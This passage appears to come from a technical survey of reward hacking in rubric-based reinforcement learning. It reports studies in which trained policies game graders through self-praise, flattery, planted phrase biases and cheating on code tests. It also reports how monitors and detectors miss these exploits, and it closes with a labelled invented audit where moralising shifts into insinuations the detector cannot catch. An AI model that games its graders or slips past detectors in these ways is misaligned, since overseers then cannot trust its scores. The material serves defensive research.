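| Overall | −1.02 |

Overall quality fell less with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, than with GPT-4o-mini. The drop with GPT-4o-mini was more than twice as large in the medical run, and in science quality fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini but only 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. Even in the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

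Most of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something. During training, the share of these criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria that required correctness or the absence of something unwanted fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. As answers got longer, they also made more claims, including more false ones. The team notes that these are correlations and that it didn't test a rubric with heavier penalties.

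The prompt for the comparison without a rubric favored short, accurate answers. It listed conciseness among the five qualities to score, and included instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rank a short accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. These instructions probably account for some of the 78.4%. But the loss of factual correctness is a real fault by almost any standard, if the judges measured it properly.

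The same run improved on HealthBench, whose rubrics also reward content more than they penalise errors. They put 76.1% of the weight on things an answer should contain, so longer and more complete answers tend to score well.

A set of flaw detectors can fail because it has no rule for a particular flaw. If a developer has rules against opening praise and unrequested moral advice but none against unwarranted certainty, improving the grader will make those two rules more reliable, but overconfident answers will still go unpenalized.

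### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Regrading thousands of answers with three leading models is expensive, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a measure that needs only the policy and the rubrics. This measure, the self-internalization gap, compares what the policy writes when it can read the rubric with what it is likely to write when it can't.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and sample ten answers to each test prompt.
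2. Calculate the average log-probability per token of each answer with the rubric still in place.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answer.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average over all answers.

In symbols, with y for an answer,

gap = average of [log p(y | prompt) − log p(y | prompt, rubric)]

where both logarithms are averages per token. The gap is normally negative, because the answers came from the policy with the rubric. If an answer averages −0.5 per token with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3, which means that a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy becomes more likely to write, unprompted, what it would write with the criteria in front of it.

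This only helps if answers written with the rubric score well on it, and they did. When the untrained model could read the rubric, the panel gave it 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. No trained version matched those scores without seeing the rubric. So the model could already satisfy most of the criteria, and reinforcement learning only partly trained it to do so without the rubric.

The gap stopped closing about halfway through training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then stayed flat or widened again, whereas with GPT-OSS-120B it kept closing until the end. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. GPT-4o-mini's own score peaked at or just before the last checkpoint, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

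Stopping at the right moment helped modestly. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13% below the best panel score, while the checkpoint with the highest training reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below it. Each setting had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The gap also can't reveal a flaw that the rubric omits, because the rubric defines the gap's target. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was still closing at the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers.

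### Finding a planted bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all the grader's biases in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

reward = clean score + α × b

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, gives the clean score from an ordinary rubric, and another looks for the feature. With α = 0.5, the feature is worth half a point, much as if a reward model overrated a certain kind of flattery by that amount. The clean score isn't a perfect measure of quality, but it shows how much of the reward came from the planted bonus.

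The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and an instruction-following set called VerInstruct. It planted one of four features in each run:

- particular words or phrases, such as the "empower" family on VerInstruct and a "feel free" closing on HealthBench
- a kindly tone, such as a blessing or a reassuring farewell
- self-praise, such as a closing remark on how well the answer meets the request
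- a fixed layout in three parts.

In six of the eight runs, the reward rose as the policy used the feature, while the clean score stalled or fell. The exceptions were the runs with the kindly tone on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those runs for the policy to find in time.

Exploitation was judged to start at the step where the bonus raised the average reward by about 0.1 and the feature appeared in a sizeable share of the highest-scoring answers. The chosen step was the most common result across 12 combinations of thresholds.

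| Prompts and planted feature | Start of exploitation | Range over all thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | Step 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, phrases | Step 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | Step 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, layout | Step 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | Step 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | Step 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

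The odds ratio in the last column measures whether the feature was more common in successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. For example, if 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.10/0.90) / (0.17/0.83), or about 0.54.

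Within each set of prompts, behaviors with a lower ratio started later. This is plausibly because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including an incidental friendly farewell. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so the clean score at first worked against it.

This pattern is suggestive, but it comes from six runs of one small model. It also doesn't hold perfectly across the two sets of prompts, since the feature with the highest ratio came third. The ratio doesn't account for how often the feature appears, which was half of what predicted exploitation in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. A feature with a ratio of 1 that appears once in 100,000 answers would probably take a long time to spread.

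### What slowed exploitation

Once exploitation started, the frequency of most features rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. Only the fixed layout spread more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it produced the words every time, the tone in 98.67% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the layout in only 66%. The policy apparently had to learn to write the layout before it could exploit it fully.

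The size of the bonus made little difference at this stage. On VerInstruct, the layout's share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. GRPO's normalisation may explain part of this, because it reduces the effect of a reward's size when the bonus is already the main difference between answers. A larger bonus did make exploitation start earlier.

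Flattery has no such protection. A compliment is at least as easy to write as the self-praise in this experiment, and a friendly tone was the first feature the policy exploited.

Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage:

| Training | VerInstruct policy on IFBench | HealthBench policy on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for words or phrases | 27.3 | 44.4 |
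| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

A general benchmark would have missed some of this. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the one trained on the clean score alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same habits.

Self-praise also appears when no one deliberately rewards it. Huang and colleagues banned it in Rubicon after seeing policies exploit their criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which models fooled rubric graders by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

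### Dating an exploit from training logs

A developer with an ordinary grader has no separate record of the bias, so Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model with tools, that tries to find when exploitation starts from what a normal training log contains: the step, prompt, answer, total reward and rubric. In its successful searches, the agent compares early answers with late ones, finds a feature that has become more common, counts it at steps in between, and reads more answers around the point where the count starts to rise.

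The best version missed the reference step by 4 to 16 steps in five of the six runs. In the sixth, for the fixed layout, it was 82 steps late, but that feature emerged so gradually that the estimate, step 383, still fell within the range in the table. Its errors totaled 120 steps, compared with 198 to 420 for Claude Code, a general coding agent, depending on the language model it used.

A simpler monitor performed much worse. It read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, without comparing one step with another, and raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Adding the reward to its input didn't reduce the misses. A single polite farewell looks harmless, and only the rising frequency of farewells reveals the problem.

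The agent was less reliable at naming the exploit. It described the kindly tone as padding with commentary. Another version of the agent identified when the self-praise on HealthBench began to within one step, but called it a formatting template. The agent can therefore help a developer find where to look, but someone has to read the answers before writing a rule.

These tests are also fairly easy in some ways. The comparison covers only runs in which exploitation happened, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run had one planted feature, and all the features leave visible traces in the text. An answer that flatters by leaving out a serious criticism would be much harder to count.

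### Moving to the opposite flaw

A policy can also respond to a rule by developing the opposite flaw. *Kimi K2* describes this risk most clearly. To prevent reward hacking, Moonshot AI banned both opening compliments and any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request.

The model grades its own answers by comparing them in pairs against these two rules, a set of general criteria and, for some prompts, human-written criteria. Developers can make a rule mandatory, but otherwise the model may weigh it against its own judgement. A flag therefore has no fixed weight, and the penalty for a compliment can't be calculated from a formula.

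The team warned about overstated certainty both because hedges are banned and because a general criterion favors a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. The warning remains in the revised report of February 2026.

The two printed rules don't mention hedging. The ban on it appears only in the discussion of limitations, which describes the rules as prohibiting self-assessment. The printed rules may be a shortened version, or the grader may have applied them more broadly than their wording. The connection is clear either way, because "this answer is complete" and "this answer may be wrong" both assess the answer.

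If the reward deducts 1 point for a hedge whether the answer is right or wrong, the policy would drop its hedges everywhere, because removing one gains 1 point however uncertain the policy is. Hedging can raise the expected reward only if a separate penalty for wrong answers is larger when they are unhedged. Suppose that penalty is 4 points larger and the policy has a probability p of being right. Leaving out the hedge then adds an average penalty of 4 × (1 − p) points, which exceeds the 1-point deduction for hedging when p is below 75%.

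Moonshot describes a possible side effect but reports no measurement of it, such as a comparison of the model's confidence with and without the rules, so this is much weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. The effect could still matter in practice, because the model answered only 31.0% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and a hedge would have been useful on many of the others.

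### Spreading beyond the rewarded prompts

A reward can also change answers to prompts on which the developer never applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. While OpenAI investigated the complaints, a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked the team to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

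The numbers didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 used the words even more. Users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with the words. OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference was, or whether the signal came from a written criterion, a learned reward model or something else.

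The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as training went on, the words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 100 to 200 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, they might go from 1 to 2 without it, which would be easy to overlook in a small sample.

OpenAI suggests that training on the model's own answers then strengthened the habit. Rewarded answers contained the creature words, some of those answers were used in later supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit before its own reinforcement learning began. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also identified as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

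The Nerdy reward encouraged a style rather than penalizing a flaw, so this case shows only that a reward's effects can spread. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is good but circumstantial, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without that reward. The habit increased similarly with and without the prompt, which suggests that it spread from one setting to the other.

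A penalty could spread in the same way. If a developer penalises compliments only in feedback on business plans, the model might also stop encouraging schoolchildren. The spread could be useful if the flaw is unwelcome everywhere, but a developer who measures the policy only on prompts where the detector runs would miss it, whether helpful or harmful.

The habit continued for a while after OpenAI removed the reward. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to tell the model in the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning them.

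## Finding and repairing gaps

Developers can look for gaps in a detector before training, during it, or after the policy has exploited one. Gaps found early are easier to fix, because closing one may take only a new rule, whereas an exploited gap can waste a whole training run. But some gaps only appear once training has changed the policy's answers.

### Before training

One simple test starts with an answer that the detector correctly flags, such as one that opens with "What a brilliant plan!" The developer makes several copies and changes each in one way, for example by paraphrasing the compliment, translating it into French or moving it to the last paragraph. Every copy is still flattering, so any copy the detector doesn't flag reveals a gap. To find false positives, the developer runs the detector on sound answers that resemble flawed ones, such as deserved praise for an excellent proof.

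Software engineers look for bugs by feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs, a method called fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to programs that check arithmetic answers, calls to software tools, and code. For each task, Ray wrote a lenient checker with typical bugs and a stricter one, then ran both on the same altered answers. An answer that only the lenient checker accepts points to a likely bug. A developer could test a flattery detector the same way, by comparing it with a more compute-intensive grader.

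The lenient arithmetic checker accepted 83% of wrong answers, often because the correct number appeared somewhere before a wrong final answer. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%. A check for contradictory answers then made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining errors. Adding rules one at a time shows which are useful, which matters because a rule that catches nothing new can still cause false positives.

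A checker can get a perfect score on a test because it fails to process the input. One existing tool that Ray tested accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them. Similarly, a praise detector that never flags a sound French answer may not recognise French. Ray planted the bugs in the lenient checkers and didn't train a language model, so the error rates don't show how common such bugs are in practice.

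These tests show what a detector misses, but not which gaps the policy is likely to exploit. To find out, the developer can sample a few thousand answers from the policy and have people or a careful grader look for flaws that the detector missed. The most urgent gaps to repair are patterns that the policy already writes often and the detector usually misses.

A pattern that doesn't appear in 2,000 sampled answers could still occur in up to about 0.15% of all answers (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, a run of 300 steps with 256 answers each would produce it about 115 times, even if training never made it more common.

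A repaired reward can also pass every test on a fixed set of answers and still make the policy worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the learned score. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Moonshot AI had warned of a similar side effect from its own rules.

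Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the policy to another flaw or lowers quality. This holds even for someone who knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the trained policy will write different answers. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

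One recommendation is to test a repair on at least two policies, measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. A developer can do this either by training the policies or by picking the highest-scoring of many answers, say 64. The second method needs no training, so the developer can use it in advance and read the answers that score highest.

### During training

A detector used as a reward becomes a less reliable measure of the flaw, because training favours the flawed answers it misses. Developers therefore need a second measure that never affects the reward.

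A held-out detector is most useful if it works differently from the rewarded one. If the reward uses a phrase list to detect flattery, a grader could check the trained policy, whereas a second, similar list would probably miss the same flattery. People should also label a random sample of answers from several checkpoints, in shuffled order and without seeing the training step, the reward or the detector's verdict. The sample must include unflagged answers, since those contain any flaws the detector missed.

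If the flaw rate falls on both the rewarded detector and the held-out measure, the policy has probably improved. If it falls only on the rewarded detector, the policy has probably found a gap in that detector. If it falls on neither, the penalty may be too small, or the flaw may be so common that GRPO has no better answers in the group to reinforce.

A held-out detector becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to choose a checkpoint or revise a rule, so it makes sense to reserve one set of prompts and human labels for the final measurement.

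Human labels are expensive, so developers have to choose which answers to check. They can start with answers that have unusually high rewards, because training reinforces those most. The log-reading agent and the self-internalization gap described earlier can also help developers choose which checkpoints to examine.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested targeted checking on programming problems. A simple check accepted answers that passed a test, but the policy could cheat by supplying its own test. A more resource-intensive check ran the real tests, but the researchers could use it on only about a third of the accepted answers. They started with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers, because catching a cheat there prevents a much larger mistake. In a group of 16, a single accepted answer has an advantage of 3.75, while eight accepted answers have an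 advantage of 0.97 each.

At the start, 24% of the policy's answers were cheats. Targeted checks reduced this to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking random groups instead, with the same penalty, left cheating at 36–52% late in training and used about twice as many resource-intensive checks.

The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. An ordinary failure earned 0.5 points and an accepted answer 3.5, but a detected cheat received −2.5. When detected cheats got 0.5 instead, targeted checks worked no better than random ones. If every accepted answer in a group is a cheat, lowering the cheats' rewards to 0.5 gives every answer in the group the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from the group.

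A developer could similarly look for missed flattery by having people read the unflagged answers with the highest advantages. Li and colleagues had a reliable test for cheating, but people often disagree about whether praise is flattery. Once the developer has used the readers' judgments to change the reward, it needs other labels to measure the result.

Another way to monitor training is to check whether the reward still tracks the real goal. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) included an alarm for falling correlation between the two. The original experiments covered games, simulated robots and navigation tasks but no language models, so their error rates are a poor guide to how well such monitoring would detect flattery. A January 2026 revision, retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator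 Stress Tests*, widened the paper's subject to language model alignment.

A developer can stress-test a reward by changing a feature of an answer that shouldn't affect its score. If removing the bold headings from a policy's answers cancels most of the increase in reward from training, the policy has probably learned to exploit the layout.

### Training a model to find the exploits

Rewording known flaws only tests patterns that someone has thought of. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, automate the search. They train a language model, the hacker, to exploit a fixed reward model. A much smaller network, the auditor, learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's activations. For each answer, it estimates the probability A that the answer is genuinely good. The hacker maximises the average of

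R + 0.5 × ln A − 0.1 × KL

where R is the learned score and KL is the divergence from the starting model. An answer that the auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses only 0.05 points, while one at 10% loses 1.15. The hacker therefore searches for answers that score highly and also fool the auditor. The auditor keeps learning from the hacker's new answers and from earlier ones that it missed.

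The auditor needs examples of exploits, but a high-scoring answer from the hacker may simply be good. The researchers choose examples with the highest values of

(1 − C) × G

G measures how far the hacker's answer outscores the answer that raters preferred. C measures how closely the activations for the hacker's answer follow the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. An answer is suspicious if it scores very high but differs from the rejected answer in an unusual way.

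With this choice, the auditor may see few examples of flattery, because C will be close to 1 if raters prefer flattering answers. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss flaws that come from the preference data. A developer could leave C out, since using G alone raised sycophancy only from 36.4% to 38.1% in their tests.

After this stage, the auditor stays fixed and an ordinary policy trains with the reward

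R × A^γ

With γ = 2, the value used for sycophancy, an answer keeps 81% of its learned score at A = 0.9 but only 4% at A = 0.2. Like the gates described earlier, this works only if the learned scores are positive.

The team tested three language models on sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on code tests. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's results on a sycophancy test, which checks whether the model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees.

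| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 |
| ODIN (separates length from quality) | 48.4% | 67.2 |
| Adv-RM (retrains on answers that reward models disagree about) | 47.6% | 72.8 |
| InFoRM (limits the information the reward model can use) | 43.7% | 65.2 |
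| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 |

The auditor prevented nearly all the increase in sycophancy and kept almost all the gain in helpfulness. It didn't reduce the sycophancy the model already had.

Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers worked less well. Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, while the auditor checks every answer throughout training. This explanation isn't fully convincing, because the auditor is also no longer updated by then, and the policy might find its gaps too in a longer run.

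On high-scoring answers, the auditor's false positive rate for sycophancy was 6.8% and its false negative rate was 8.6%. Its reported AUROC was 0.82, which is too low to come from the same test, so the auditor probably performs worse on other kinds of answers.

Unlike a phrase list, the auditor also offered some protection against exploits it hadn't trained on. In a separate comparison, sycophancy was 72.4% with ordinary PPO, 42.1% with an auditor trained only on excessive length, and 38.4% with one trained on sycophancy. An auditor trained on code cheating reduced it only to 54.8%.

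The method took about 72 hours on eight graphics processors, and it needs access to the reward model's activations. The team didn't test it on undeserved praise or moralising.

### Repairs after an exploit

Once a policy has exploited a gap, the developer can change the detector, the reward model, the data or the length of training.

| Repair | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | Writing and testing it | The policy switches to another missed pattern |
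| Widen a criterion | New error measurements, and often a more expensive grader | More flags on sound answers |
| Retrain the reward model | Labelled comparisons, new weights and another training run | A bias in the opposite direction |
| Filter the data | Searching the data and training again | The habit has another source |
| Stop earlier | A held-out measure, and any later improvement | The gap remains in the next run |

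A narrow rule is quick to write, but the evidence that it works is weak. In the masking runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy always found another pattern to exploit. Rubicon's developers published no comparison with training that left out their defence rubric.

Widening a criterion can catch wordings that nobody has listed. For example, "praises the question" could become "praises the user or their work more than the evidence supports". Ray compared two existing arithmetic checkers. The more lenient one accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and the stricter one accepted none. The stricter one couldn't parse 24 of the 100 answers, compared with 10 for the other, but both accepted all 40 correct answers. However, the test was small, and a flattery criterion is much harder to apply than an arithmetic one.

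Retraining the reward model addresses why the flaw earns reward. In the table above, it cut sycophancy from 67.6% to 43.1%, but also lowered helpfulness by nearly nine points. It can also overcorrect. Developers curated the training data of several newer reward models to remove a bias towards long answers. Fein and colleagues found that some of these models now penalise length so much that they can score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

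Fein and colleagues also tested a repair that removes one direction from the reward model's activations and needs only a few labelled examples. It reduced the biases toward long answers and against hedging without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. Afterwards, each reward model preferred direct answers on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers where it had ranked them incorrectly. This would be a useful repair for false authority, but it didn't work for sycophancy.

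Filtering works best when the flaw has a recognisable form and the data clearly contains it, as with OpenAI's goblins. Blank and colleagues had little success filtering out sycophancy, which in their case did not meet both conditions.

Stopping training earlier is the fastest repair if a good checkpoint exists. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stopping at step 200 would have helped the medical policy trained with the weaker grader but held back the one trained with the stronger grader. A developer who stops early still has to close the gap before training for longer.

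A developer can combine these repairs, for example by returning to an earlier checkpoint, widening the criterion and resuming training. If several rules compensate for the same bias in the reward model, retraining that model is probably worthwhile.

### An invented audit of a moralising detector

This example and its figures are invented. A developer wants to penalise moral judgements that users haven't asked for. The first rule searches the last two sentences of each answer for "unethical", "morally wrong" and "you should". Before training, the developer tests it on 100 moralising answers and 100 sound answers that look similar.

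The rule flags 21 of the moralising answers and 22 of the sound ones, so it does no better than chance on this test. The first revision searches the whole answer and adds more phrases, including some in French and Spanish. The table shows how many answers of each kind the detector flags, with the results of a later, second revision in the last column.

| Test answers | Number | First rule | First revision | Second revision |
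|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moralising: listed phrase at the end | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Moralising: listed phrase at the start | 20 | 0 | 20 | 19 |
| Moralising: paraphrase | 20 | 1 | 6 | 17 |
| Moralising: French or Spanish | 20 | 0 | 13 | 18 |
| Moralising: insinuation | 20 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Sound: moral advice the user requested | 40 | 14 | 29 | 2 |
| Sound: safety warning | 40 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Sound: fictional dialogue | 20 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

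The detector's first revision flags 52 of the 100 sound answers, but the developer chose these to be difficult. It flags only 20 in a sample of 1,000 ordinary ones. It misses every insinuation, such as "I trust your wife knows about this", but the policy rarely writes these. The developer decides to start training.

At three checkpoints, readers label 200 answers without knowing which step they come from.

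| Step | Share the detector flags | Share the readers consider moralising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 15% |
| 100 | 5% | 11% |
| 200 | 1% | 13% |

The policy still moralises, though the detector now flags almost nothing. Insinuations made up 2 of the 30 moralising answers at step 0 and 21 of the 26 at step 200. The false positives have also reduced how often the policy gives a clear answer when users ask whether something is wrong, from 90% to 62%.

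In the second revision, the developer replaces the phrase list with a grader that reads both the prompt and the answer. Its criterion is: "The answer criticises the user's character or conduct, or hints at bad intentions, and the user did not ask for a moral opinion. Practical warnings, quotations and fictional dialogue do not count." The grader must quote the offending sentence.

The new detector flags 84 moralising answers and 6 sound ones on the original test. These results may be too optimistic, because the developer wrote the criterion after seeing the test cases. New test cases would give a fairer estimate.

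The developer returns to the step 0 checkpoint and trains again. At step 200, the grader flags 1% of answers and the readers find moralising in 5%, or 10 of 200. With a sample this size, the true rate could be from about 3% to 9%. The policy again answers moral questions clearly, 88% of the time. Most of the remaining moralising takes a new form, such as "Most people in your position would want to be honest", so the developer has to decide whether a third revision is worthwhile.

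### Whether patching ever ends

Patching might not be endless, even if every patch reveals another gap, because each patch could leave only patterns that are rarer or that earn less reward.

Rarity mainly delays a pattern's spread. In the formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs, a pattern with a tenth of the exposure takes about eleven times as long to spread. That delay may be enough for a short run, but stronger or longer training can still cause rare patterns to spread.

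A lower reward gives better protection. If a pattern that the detectors miss scores below a sound answer, stronger optimisation makes it less common, so it doesn't need another rule. But a developer can't check the scores on every prompt, and retraining the reward model could make the pattern score above a sound answer again.

In principle, a reward model without the flaw would need no patch, because training would not teach a policy to flatter users if flattery lowered its score. But sycophancy persisted in all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, and Lamparth and colleagues found with a length penalty that suppressing one bias can strengthen another.

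A reward model also has to score flattery lower, because if flattery had no effect on the score, a habit of flattery from supervised fine-tuning would remain. This requires training data that distinguishes undeserved praise from deserved praise, and the people who label that data face the same difficult cases as the people who write the detectors.
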